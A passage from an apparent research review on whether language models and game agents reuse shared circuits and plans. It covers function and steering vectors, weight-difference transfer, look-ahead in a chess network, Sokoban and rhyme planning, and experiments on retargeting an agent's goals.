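If shared circuits explain generalisation, a model should do better on a new version of a task when it reuses the circuit from the old one. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested this in 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models solved sums written in digits or in English, Spanish or Italian words. For each format, the researchers identified the 1% of feed-forward neurons that contributed most to the model's answers, right or wrong.

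| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two random sets of 1% would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is about fourteen times what chance would produce. The correlations across models are weaker evidence than they look, because there are only 13 models and some other factor might produce both higher accuracy and more consistent circuits.

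Comparing problems within a single model avoids this difficulty. When a model made little use of the digit circuit on a problem written in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. When it used the circuit more, it was more likely to be right but still often failed. Using the circuit therefore seems nearly necessary for success in a new format, but far from sufficient. De Varda and colleagues compared predictors of error in one model and found that, for Spanish and Italian, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted errors better than its use of the circuit did. They also note that they identified which neurons the formats share, but not what those neurons compute.

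All the circuits in these studies carry out short operations, such as copying a word, recalling a capital or adding a few numbers. The methods depend on the operations being short, because they compare prompts that differ in only one detail and measure the effect on a brief answer. The missing-fact routine may run for thousands of tokens and several searches, and nobody knows in advance which detail of the prompt should trigger it. Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts without starting from a chosen task, might avoid some of these restrictions.

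In the terms used for research agents, most of these circuits implement primitives or very short sequences of them. Both sides of the dispute can accept that tasks share primitives, because a network would need heads that compare, suppress and copy whether it found missing facts with one general routine or with a hundred narrow habits.

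## Moving a reasoning step from one task to another by intervention

Researchers test whether two tasks share a step by recording the activations that accompany the step in one task, adding them while the model works on the other, and checking whether the step appears there. This is a more direct test than comparing circuit overlap.

### Function vectors

The method comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). Language models can pick up a simple task from examples in the prompt. For instance, given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should continue with "late". Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate.

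They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated anything, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. A head mattered if this made the right answer more probable. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten heads with the largest effect across many tasks. If $A$ is this set of heads and $\bar{a}_j^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $j$ on task $t$, the function vector for the task is

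$$v_t = \sum_{j \in A} \bar{a}_j^{\,t}.$$

Adding the antonym vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network made GPT-J produce antonyms from a prompt that contained only one word. Over six tasks, GPT-J's average accuracy on such prompts rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only words that the model got right when the prompt contained examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When asked to complete "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time on its own and 67.7% with the vector.

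The antonym vector seems to work more like a call to a procedure elsewhere in the network than a dictionary of antonyms. A few thousand numbers can't hold such a dictionary, and adding the vector in the late layers, where little computation remains, has much less effect. The vector also does more than make certain words more likely. Todd and colleagues built a substitute that favoured the same 100 words, and accuracy on bare prompts was 4.8% with the substitute and 48.2% with the original.

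A vector can trigger a procedure only if the network already contains it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built similar vectors for 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They worked best on tasks that the model could already partly do without them, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87 depending on the model. A vector for naming the category a word belongs to reached 90% accuracy in one Gemma model but only 9% in one Llama model, even with the best layer and strength chosen for each. Vectors that worked well on a task usually still worked when the prompt was reworded.

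### Primitives from written solutions

Function vectors call up a single answer. Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoTrace*, adapted the method to steps inside long written solutions. The steps are primitives such as finding the nearest city or adding up distances. Most of their experiments used Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version with further training in reasoning. The models solved four kinds of problem:

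- In the travelling-salesperson problem, the model looks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start.
- In 3-SAT, it decides whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of logical clauses.
- AIME is an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.
- In graph navigation, the model reads a shuffled list of connected rooms and finds the shortest route from one room to another.

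The researchers recorded Phi-4's activations in layer 17 of 40 at every token of a few solutions. They used a standard algorithm to group tokens with similar activations into 50 clusters, then read the tokens in context and labelled the clusters that had a clear role. They also gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 50 tokens from each cluster, with 15 tokens of context on either side, and its labels largely agreed with theirs.

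To turn a cluster into a primitive vector $v$, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads at that cluster's tokens over 100 responses (an appendix gives the total as 200, half from each model). They then added the vector to the residual stream $h$ while the model was writing:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. A positive value should make the step more common, and a negative value should suppress it. For example, subtracting the vector for computing distances made Phi-4 less likely to compute a distance.

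The 35 heads make up about 2% of the model's heads and are the same for every primitive. Lippl and colleagues chose them by running Todd and colleagues' procedure on word tasks such as finding antonyms and naming capital cities. The method therefore assumes that the heads that identify a word task also carry information about which reasoning step to take.

The role of a cluster was not always obvious from its tokens. One was active mainly on the total length of a finished tour, but only on totals that the model went on to compare or check. The researchers guessed that this cluster helped start the checking, and its vector did increase words associated with checking and comparison.

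Phi-4-Reasoning does better than Phi-4 on the travelling-salesperson problem, although its extra training did not include that problem. The clusters showed that its solutions contained more nearest-city choices and more verification, while Phi-4 tended either to try every tour or to guess. Reasoning training may have improved performance here by making widely useful steps more frequent, but counting the steps can't show that they caused the improvement.

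### Effects on route planning

Under the nearest-neighbour rule, the traveller always goes to the closest unvisited city. One of the study's problems has six cities, numbered 0 to 5. A traveller starting at city 0 goes first to city 5, which is the closest at a distance of 37. Continuing to follow the rule gives the tour 0–5–4–1–3–2–0, with a length of $37 + 26 + 28 + 27 + 32 + 45 = 195$. This is the shortest of the 60 possible tours, though the rule does not always find the shortest one.

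To test the vectors, Lippl and colleagues gave Phi-4 a problem with some random tours already written into its answer, then injected one vector while the model continued that answer. They measured the share of new tours that followed the nearest-neighbour rule, the number of distinct valid tours, how soon the model added up distances, how soon it began its final answer, and how many words suggesting verification or comparison it used. For each measure, a vector with a matching label had the largest effect.

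The table gives these effects as percentage changes from the model's behaviour without the vector. It also gives the effects at one fixed setting (layer 17, $\alpha = 1.25$) and those of a substitute vector rebuilt from the 100 words that the original promotes most. For the two timing measures, a negative number means the behaviour came earlier.

| Vector | Measure | Largest effect | Fixed setting | Rebuilt from words |
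|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of nearest-neighbour tours | +56.1% | +0.7% | +21.1% |
| Generate a path | Distinct tours | +143.9% | +58.4% | +62.0% |
| Compute a distance | Time to first distance sum | −86.5% | −85.9% | −71.9% |
| Final answer | Time to final answer | −81.5% | −60.5% | −16.2% |
| Compare or verify (second cluster) | Verification words | +706.5% | −26.1% | +71.7% |
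| Compare or verify (first cluster) | Comparison words | +1103.7% | +30.5% | +2458.5% |

The "largest effect" column reports the largest result over six layers and a range of strengths, which exaggerates effects because the measurements are noisy. If a vector did nothing and 30 combinations of layer and strength gave independent readings with a standard deviation of 10%, the largest reading would still average about 20% above the baseline. Noise of this size can't explain a rise of 144%, but it could account for some of the smaller effects that vectors had on measures unrelated to their labels.

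At the fixed setting, the nearest-neighbour vector had almost no effect on the share of nearest-neighbour tours, while the first compare-or-verify vector raised that share by 8.9%. Lippl and colleagues explain that the nearest-neighbour vector works better in earlier layers. They call it the only exception to the match between label and behaviour, but the second compare-or-verify vector lowered the number of verification words by 26.1%, so only four of the six matches hold at this setting.

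In the best-case results, the vectors also had large effects on steps other than their own. The distance vector raised the number of verification words by up to 198.9%, the nearest-neighbour vector by 104.3% and the final-answer vector by 82.6%. Some of this spillover comes from choosing the best setting separately for each combination of vector and measure. With each vector kept at the setting that worked best for its own step, the final-answer vector lowered verification words by 48.9%, and the distance vector's effect on them shrank to 35.9%.

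That analysis showed that four of the six vectors, at the settings that best induced their steps, cut the number of distinct tours by 95% to 100%. Phi-4 did more of the induced step but almost stopped proposing routes. In a working sub-procedure, a step finishes and the next one begins, but here the vector kept pushing the model towards the same step.

The substitutes rebuilt from words test whether the vectors simply promote vocabulary. On most measures, the substitute was much weaker than the original. For comparison words it was more than twice as strong as the original, so the model may have used more of those words without comparing more tours. The final-answer result is firmer because the researchers also checked for a complete, correctly formatted answer with a valid tour. Such answers appeared up to 62% earlier with the vector, so Phi-4 was doing more than writing the tag that opens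 an answer.

### Carrying a vector into another task

In the experiments above, both the vectors and the tests came from the travelling-salesperson problem. Lippl and colleagues also ran two experiments with vectors from other tasks. In the first, they built vectors from a simple exercise in which the model reads a short path of letters or numbers and returns its first or last item. After Phi-4 mentioned a path while working on a travelling-salesperson problem, they injected one of these vectors as it wrote the next 20 tokens.

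The first-node vector made Phi-4 mention the first city on the path more often ($p < 10^{-6}$) but not the last ($p = 0.88$). The last-node vector made it mention the last city more often ($p < 10^{-6}$) but not the first ($p = 0.74$). This selectivity matters because a vector that just disrupted the model, or made it talk more about cities in general, should have affected mentions of both. This is the study's best evidence that a step from one task can work in another, but picking out one end of a path is a very small step, and the researchers did not test whether it helped with the problem.

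In the second experiment, four vectors from AIME solutions changed how Phi-4 planned routes. They represented solving an equation, verification, planning the final answer and spatial reasoning. Each significantly increased the number of distinct tours and the share that followed the nearest-neighbour rule, the latter by 2.8% to 6.2%.

These results are harder to interpret because all four vectors changed the same two measures in the same direction. There is no obvious reason why a vector for planning a final answer should make a model try more tours. Phi-4-Reasoning typically tries more tours and more nearest-neighbour tours, and the researchers built the vectors from its responses as well as Phi-4's. Some AIME clusters, including the one for verification, occurred almost exclusively in Phi-4-Reasoning's responses. The vectors may therefore have carried that model's general style into Phi-4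 along with, or instead of, four separate steps. The evidence of transfer would have been stronger if the verification vector had increased checking but not equation-solving.

### Adding vectors together

If vectors act as calls to procedures, adding two of them might call a combination. Todd and colleagues tested this with a list of countries, "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They had vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item, and giving the capital of the first item, and combined them to ask for the capital of the last:

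$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}.$$

GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time with this vector, compared with 32% when its prompt contained ten worked examples. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word of a list into French, where accuracy was 6%, compared with 45% from examples.

Lippl and colleagues also tried a combination that is closer to a two-step procedure. The model reads two paths, such as B-O-Q-D-A and C-W-V, along with rewards for some letters, and has to return whichever path's final letter has the higher reward. If A is worth 65, V 15 and Y 75, the answer is A, because Y is not on either path. One vector came from a task about identifying the last letter of a path, and the other from a task about comparing two rewards. Without the vectors, Llama-3-8B could solve the combined problem only when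 its prompt contained examples. With the sum of the two vectors, it did almost as well without examples.

The researchers then tried the same approach in Phi-4, Phi-4-Reasoning and several Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. It worked in only some of them, and the researchers suggest this may be because different models implement composition differently. These models are all small by current standards, so the results don't establish whether vectors add more reliably in larger ones.

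Even where the sum works, it combines both requests without specifying their order. The network still has to find the last letters and compare their rewards in a workable sequence. Llama-3-8B could already do this when given examples, so the experiment shows that two vectors can together identify a combined task the model can do, but not that they can assemble a procedure it lacks.

### Moving changes in the weights

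Activation vectors last only as long as someone adds them. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, changed the weights themselves. They took two Qwen2.5 models that started from the same weights. One had supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the other had reinforcement learning on the same data. They subtracted the first model's weights from the second's and added the difference to a third, the standard Qwen2.5 instruction-following model:

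$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + (\theta_{\text{RL}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}}).$$

The subtraction should remove what both kinds of training taught and leave what reinforcement learning added. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, adding this difference to the target model raised GSM8K accuracy from 45.1% to 47.7%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to 33.4%.

Zbeeb and colleagues also report a larger gain, to 50.0%, when the prompt told the model to think step by step. They do not compare this result with the unmodified model given the same instruction, so some of the extra gain may come from the prompt. Each result comes from a single run.

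Their largest gain was on five logic, arithmetic and tracking tasks from BigBenchHard, where the smaller model's score rose from 6.7% to 16.9%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained less than one point on the same tasks. Three of the tasks are multiple choice, and guessing on those would give an overall score of about 11%. The smaller model therefore scored below chance before the change, perhaps because it often failed to give an answer in the required form. Better formatting could explain part of its improvement.

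The gains between subjects were small. A difference derived from programming raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.1 points, and one derived from mathematics raised accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, by 1.8 points, or about three more correct answers out of 164.

These results are evidence that a training gain can be transferred between closely related models, but they don't show that the gain consists of a distinct reasoning procedure. The difference covers more than a billion weights and includes everything that reinforcement learning changed, such as answer length, how often the model checks its arithmetic and how it presents a result. If training had taught many narrow habits instead, adding the difference could improve the target model just as much. The method also requires models with the same architecture and ideally the same starting weights. Weight changes tend to remain compatible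 between models that share starting weights, whatever those changes encode.

Zbeeb and colleagues added the whole difference at once. To isolate a procedure, researchers would have to divide the difference into parts and find one that changes a particular step in several subjects without changing other steps.

### Inducing a step and choosing it

In the activation experiments so far, the researchers decided which vector to add, where, how strongly and when to start, and in most cases they kept adding it until the text ended. In terms of the options framework, these experiments test whether the model has a policy that someone can trigger, while the researcher supplies the initiation set and the stopping rule. A model that can carry out a step under these conditions may still never take it on its own.

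To examine how training affects this, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that had learned to reason by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The trained version often backtracks, frequently writing "Wait" when it changes approach. Gandhi and colleagues had found that practice in backtracking and verification helps a model learn from later reinforcement learning.

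Ward and colleagues ran both the base model and the trained model on the same written solutions and took their activations from layer 10, 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. For each model, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average at these positions to get a vector. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 would mean the same direction). Adding the base model's vector to the trained model's activations reliably made it backtrack more. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

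The base model therefore already had a signal that precedes backtracking in the trained model, but it did not backtrack in response. Training seems to have connected that signal to backtracking. The signal may mean something like "this approach is in doubt", though the researchers did not establish its meaning.

The paper presents the result as an existence proof in a single model. The direction was active in many places where the model did not backtrack and was sometimes absent when it did, so other signals must contribute. The main measure was the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". Even random noise made "Wait" noticeably more common, though the vector had a much larger effect.

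In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) separated the ability to take a reasoning step from the choice of when to take it. They studied nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a version trained to reason. For each pair, they sorted the sentences in the reasoning-trained model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning behaviour and trained a vector to induce each category in the base model.

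They then built a hybrid in which the base model generated the answer while the trained model processed the same text. When both models predicted the same next token, the hybrid used it. Otherwise, the trained model's activations determined a category, and the hybrid added the corresponding vector to the base model. The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid closed.

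For one pair with 32 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning, the base model scored 69.5% on GSM8K, the hybrid 95.5% and the trained model 97.2%. The hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap between the base and trained models. On a harder set of mathematics problems, it recovered 60%. On average, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four pairs trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the four trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The hybrids for the reinforcement-learning pairs steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens.

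Control experiments on two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning show that both the step and its timing mattered. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap in each pair. With a randomly chosen category it recovered 20% to 28%, and with random directions of the same length the hybrid did worse than the base model. Steering at random positions recovered 28% of the gap in the larger pair and reduced accuracy in the smaller one.

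Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps that the base model can already take, while imitation teaches new steps. The hybrid recovered almost nothing on the imitation pair that Ward and colleagues also studied, which is consistent with their failure to make the base model backtrack. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the poor recovery after imitation could also mean that their method failed to find good vectors.

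The vectors may also have added some skill, because the researchers trained them to predict the trained model's next tokens. More importantly for understanding how a model chooses a step, the hybrid still needed the trained model to decide when to apply the vectors. The experiment supports the idea that timing is a large part of what reinforcement learning adds in mathematics, but the researchers did not examine how the trained model chooses the timing or whether this ability would carry over to another subject.

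Gillen and mattmacdermott disagree about how a model recognises that a reasoning step is needed. A model might recognise the need to check a result in any kind of work, or it might have learned separate cues for algebra and programming. Either could trigger the same step, and adding a vector by hand bypasses the cues, so the intervention can't distinguish between the two.

The missing-fact routine depends heavily on its trigger. The nearest equivalent in this research is knowledge augmentation, in which a model brings in outside knowledge to refine its reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) includes it among the behaviours to steer in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. But a model can bring in knowledge without noticing that it needs any. If a constant vector made the research agent consult more sources, it might look up who Hale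 was, but also the year of the council vote, which was already in the question.

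## Planning inside networks, and whether it can be given a new goal

In the experiments with added vectors, a researcher or a second model decided which step came next. A network that plans makes this choice itself, based on a future result. To show that a network plans, researchers must first find a representation of a future state before that state occurs. They must then change the representation and see whether the present action also changes, because probes often recover information that a network never uses. Finally, they must check whether the same process works for other goals.

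Most studies skip this last check, although it matters most for reuse. Suppose a network's action is $f(s, g)$, where $s$ is the current situation and $g$ is the goal. A chess network trained only to win doesn't need $g$ as an input, because training can build the goal into $f$. Such a network might look many moves ahead and still be unable to pursue any other goal. To test whether a network's planning can be given a new goal, a researcher replaces $g$ with $g'$ and checks whether the resulting actions lead to $g'$. The test is most informative if training never rewarded $g'$, because otherwise the network may have learned a separate set of responses for each goal and switch between them.

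### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a separate program that explores possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without that program, so it had to choose each move in a single forward pass. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so every square has its own activations.

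The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, something in its activations should single out h4 before it makes the first move.

To look for this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that gives each square $y$ a score,

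$$h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1},$$

where $h_y$ is the activation at that square, $h_{t_1}$ is the activation at the square where the first move lands, and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The highest score is the probe's guess at where the third move will land (counting both players' moves). After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a randomly initialised copy of Leela.

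Activation patching showed that Leela uses this information. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, overwriting the activations on the third move's landing square reduced the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, the largest reduction from any other square in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

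One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and reduced them far more than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads attend along the lines on which a particular type of piece can move. When the researchers blocked the relevant piece's heads from passing on information from the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Those heads probably do simpler work as well, so Leela seems to use some of the same parts to process where pieces are now and where they might be later.

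The network has 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly over its 15 layers. This fits Vendrov's point that a transformer needs a separate copy of an operation at each depth where it uses it. This version of Leela learned by imitating the results of searches that an earlier version ran with the external program, so training may have compressed part of that search into the network, as amortised computation.

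Jenner and colleagues tested look-ahead along one line of play and did not examine whether Leela compares several. Cruz's follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), found evidence that Leela considers alternative lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms at different distances. This behaviour varied greatly between positions. Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets" because, according to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. This is a small example of the overriding patterns that Gillen allowed for in the dialogue.

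Jenner and colleagues found strong evidence that a future move influences Leela's present one. They did not try to give Leela a different goal, such as forcing a draw from a winning position, so we don't know whether the look-ahead could serve any purpose except winning.

### Plans in a puzzle game

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned to play on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The agent had no built-in model of what its moves would do. Its network, unlike Leela's, is recurrent and runs its three layers three times before each move.

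The researchers trained one linear probe to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could answer up, down, left, right or never. Each had only 160 parameters and read the activations at a single position, yet both did far better than probes that read the level directly.

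Together, the predictions form a map of the agent's intended route. Bush and colleagues watched routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one level, the map first showed an impossible direct route, then a longer one that worked. The maps also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting. We would expect this if the network were still planning during those steps, whereas a network that only reacted immediately would gain little from the delay.

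To test whether the map guides behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. At chosen squares they changed the activation $h_{x,y}$ to

$$h'_{x,y} = h_{x,y} + w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the probe's vector for an answer such as "never" or "down". They marked the short route as "never" and pointed the agent, or a box, towards the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, averaged over five sets of probes, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

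| Layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes worked, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. The probe vectors worked much more often. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the map also changed to fit the new route.

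The agent's route changed here, but its goal stayed the same. The closest thing to a test of reuse was a set of unfamiliar levels, where the agent still formed plans when there were extra boxes and targets, or when walls appeared and disappeared during play. The levels required the same kind of result under new conditions, so this is near transfer. Bush and colleagues also report planning in an agent of the same design that plays another game, Mini PacMan. That suggests this kind of network can learn to plan in more than one environment, but it doesn't show that a planner learned in one game works in the other.

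### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A rhyming couplet poses a similar problem for a language model, because the second line has to make sense and also end on a word that rhymes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, made up of features, which are units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They used these features in place of a probe.

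Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words in the middle of the line to lead to "habit". The planned word therefore affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

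Lindsey and colleagues then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the poem they examined position by position, the injection worked only at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their method may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan.

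Of the three cases, this one comes closest to retargeting. The injected word was an arbitrary target that often didn't rhyme, and the model still wrote a line leading to it. In a verse about a bot called Claude, it produced "who tried to be helpful and green". But every goal in this experiment was the last word of a line, so it doesn't test whether the machinery that leads a line to a chosen word also helps the model lead an experiment to a chosen result.

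Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in a wider range of tasks, using Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a particular word later and shapes the words leading up to that word. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to say "accountant" has to write "an" first. Only the largest model reliably wrote "an", and the smallest two always wrote "a".

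Some of the failures occurred even though the models had the knowledge they needed. In another task, smaller models worked out that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog". In the "an" task, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also had features for the planned word, but far fewer were active when they failed than when they succeeded. Multiplying the activity of these features by five made "an" much more likely. As with backtracking in the base model that Ward and colleagues studied, the network had a usable part that it often did not use.

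The Qwen models often identified a rhyme early in a couplet but seldom shaped the line to suit it. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the models towards chosen words in prose, both kinds of effect appeared and grew with model size. The models can therefore write towards a given word outside poems too. But the features in these experiments represent the words themselves, so the results don't establish that one planning mechanism handles articles, verbs and rhymes.

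Models also differ in how they rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples, although that estimate rests on five pairs of poems and the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 78%. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models, which continued to use the last word of the first line as they wrote and made little use of the information at the line break.

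In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried from the first line's last word, the rhyme switched in 57% of samples, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing everything. A plan can therefore be located in a few components of one model and have no comparable location in others that write equally good couplets, so a method of editing plans that works in one model may not work in another.

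Some newer models do part of their reasoning in vectors that they never turn into words. At a series of reserved positions, the output of the last layer becomes the input to the first. This matters for reuse because it lets a model apply one set of components to a problem and then to a subproblem, without a second copy of them. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses the same combination of probes and interventions to test whether these vectors carry structured, multi-step inference.

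### The proposal to retarget the search

If a network contains a general-purpose search of the kind johnswentworth expects, developers might be able to control what it searches for. He proposed this in 2022 under the name "retarget the search". Developers would locate the part of the network that holds the current goal, replace that goal with one of their own, and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

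The proposal assumes that training produces a general search process with a goal input that researchers can find and edit. It also assumes that the network's internal concepts match human concepts well enough for someone to write the new goal using them.

The second assumption has some support in simple cases. The feature for "green" in Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to that word in a variety of contexts, and the researchers could use it as a target without further training. But a goal such as "find out why the classifier improved, and don't use anyone else's server" contains several concepts related in a specific way, which a feature for a single word can't express.

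One objection to the first assumption is that a network may have no separate search module. It could mix its knowledge, goal and methods in the same weights, or it could rely on many separate heuristics, as Vendrov expected. In either case, it might pursue a result competently without storing that result anywhere a researcher could overwrite it. The Sokoban experiments illustrate this problem. Bush and colleagues could read and edit the agent's route square by square, but this route was the product of planning, and they did not isolate a component that represents the goal of putting boxes on targets.

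Reuse doesn't require a separate module. People often change a language model's goal by changing its prompt, and the model then uses the same weights for the new task. But the new prompt could also just select a different set of routines, so behaviour after a prompt change can't by itself show whether the model has a planner that can take a new goal or a large collection of routines. Editing the inside of a network gives the experimenter more control over what changes and what stays the same.

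### Giving one agent new goals

*Searching for Goals*, a blog post inspired by johnswentworth's proposal, reports an attempt to do this. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters. It played Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools, fight monsters and earn rewards for increasingly complex achievements. The experimenters chose the game because they thought it might encourage long-range reasoning that could serve many goals.

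The researchers first looked for the goal in the agent's activations. Linear probes predicted the agent's likely goals accurately, but so did probes given only the game's observations. The agent's view and inventory usually made the next sensible action clear, so the probes' accuracy was not evidence of a stored goal. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

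The experimenters then trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as for killing cows or building bridges across water, while penalising large changes to the weights. They took the weights that had changed most in each copy and put them into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original agent score as well on the new reward as the copy trained on it.

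This experiment comes closest of these to testing reuse directly. The experimenters kept the agent in the same world, left almost all of its network unchanged, and tried to change only its goal. If the network had contained a general planner, a small edit could have changed the goal, and the rest of the network would have planned how to reach the new one.

The transplants fit that account, but they fit another at least as well. An agent that already hunts cows when it is hungry may only need a stronger tendency to hunt them. Most of the new rewards were for things the agent had already been rewarded for doing once per game, and the rest were for actions that helped it explore. The changed weights also seemed specific to each goal, with no shared set that could represent any goal it was given. The experimenters concluded that the agent had partly retargetable "goal-conditioned reflexes" but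 no retargetable long-horizon reasoning. They called the transplant evidence inconclusive on whether the agent holds information about goals that someone could use to redirect it more generally.

On its own, this result is weak evidence against Gillen. The agent was tiny, the search for stored goals used only linear probes, and if the next action is usually obvious from the screen, training puts little pressure on the agent to plan. The result does support mattmacdermott's claim that an agent can complete a long sequence of purposeful-looking achievements without a planner that works for arbitrary goals. The networks that Kobayashi and colleagues steered could pursue longer sequences of subgoals than they had seen, but they too were combining subgoals they had already learned.

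A sharper version of the experiment would give the agent a goal it had never pursued, one that required several familiar actions in an unfamiliar order. Strengthening one reflex would not be enough to reach that goal.

### A shared workspace

Even a network without a separate planner could reuse its parts more easily if they exchanged results in a common format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports evidence of such a format in several Claude models. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences.

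They looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

which is the average effect of a small change in the residual stream at position $t$ on the final layer at that position or a later one. The average covers a thousand texts, so it smooths out whatever is peculiar to a single context. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider", for example, is the one that generally makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later.

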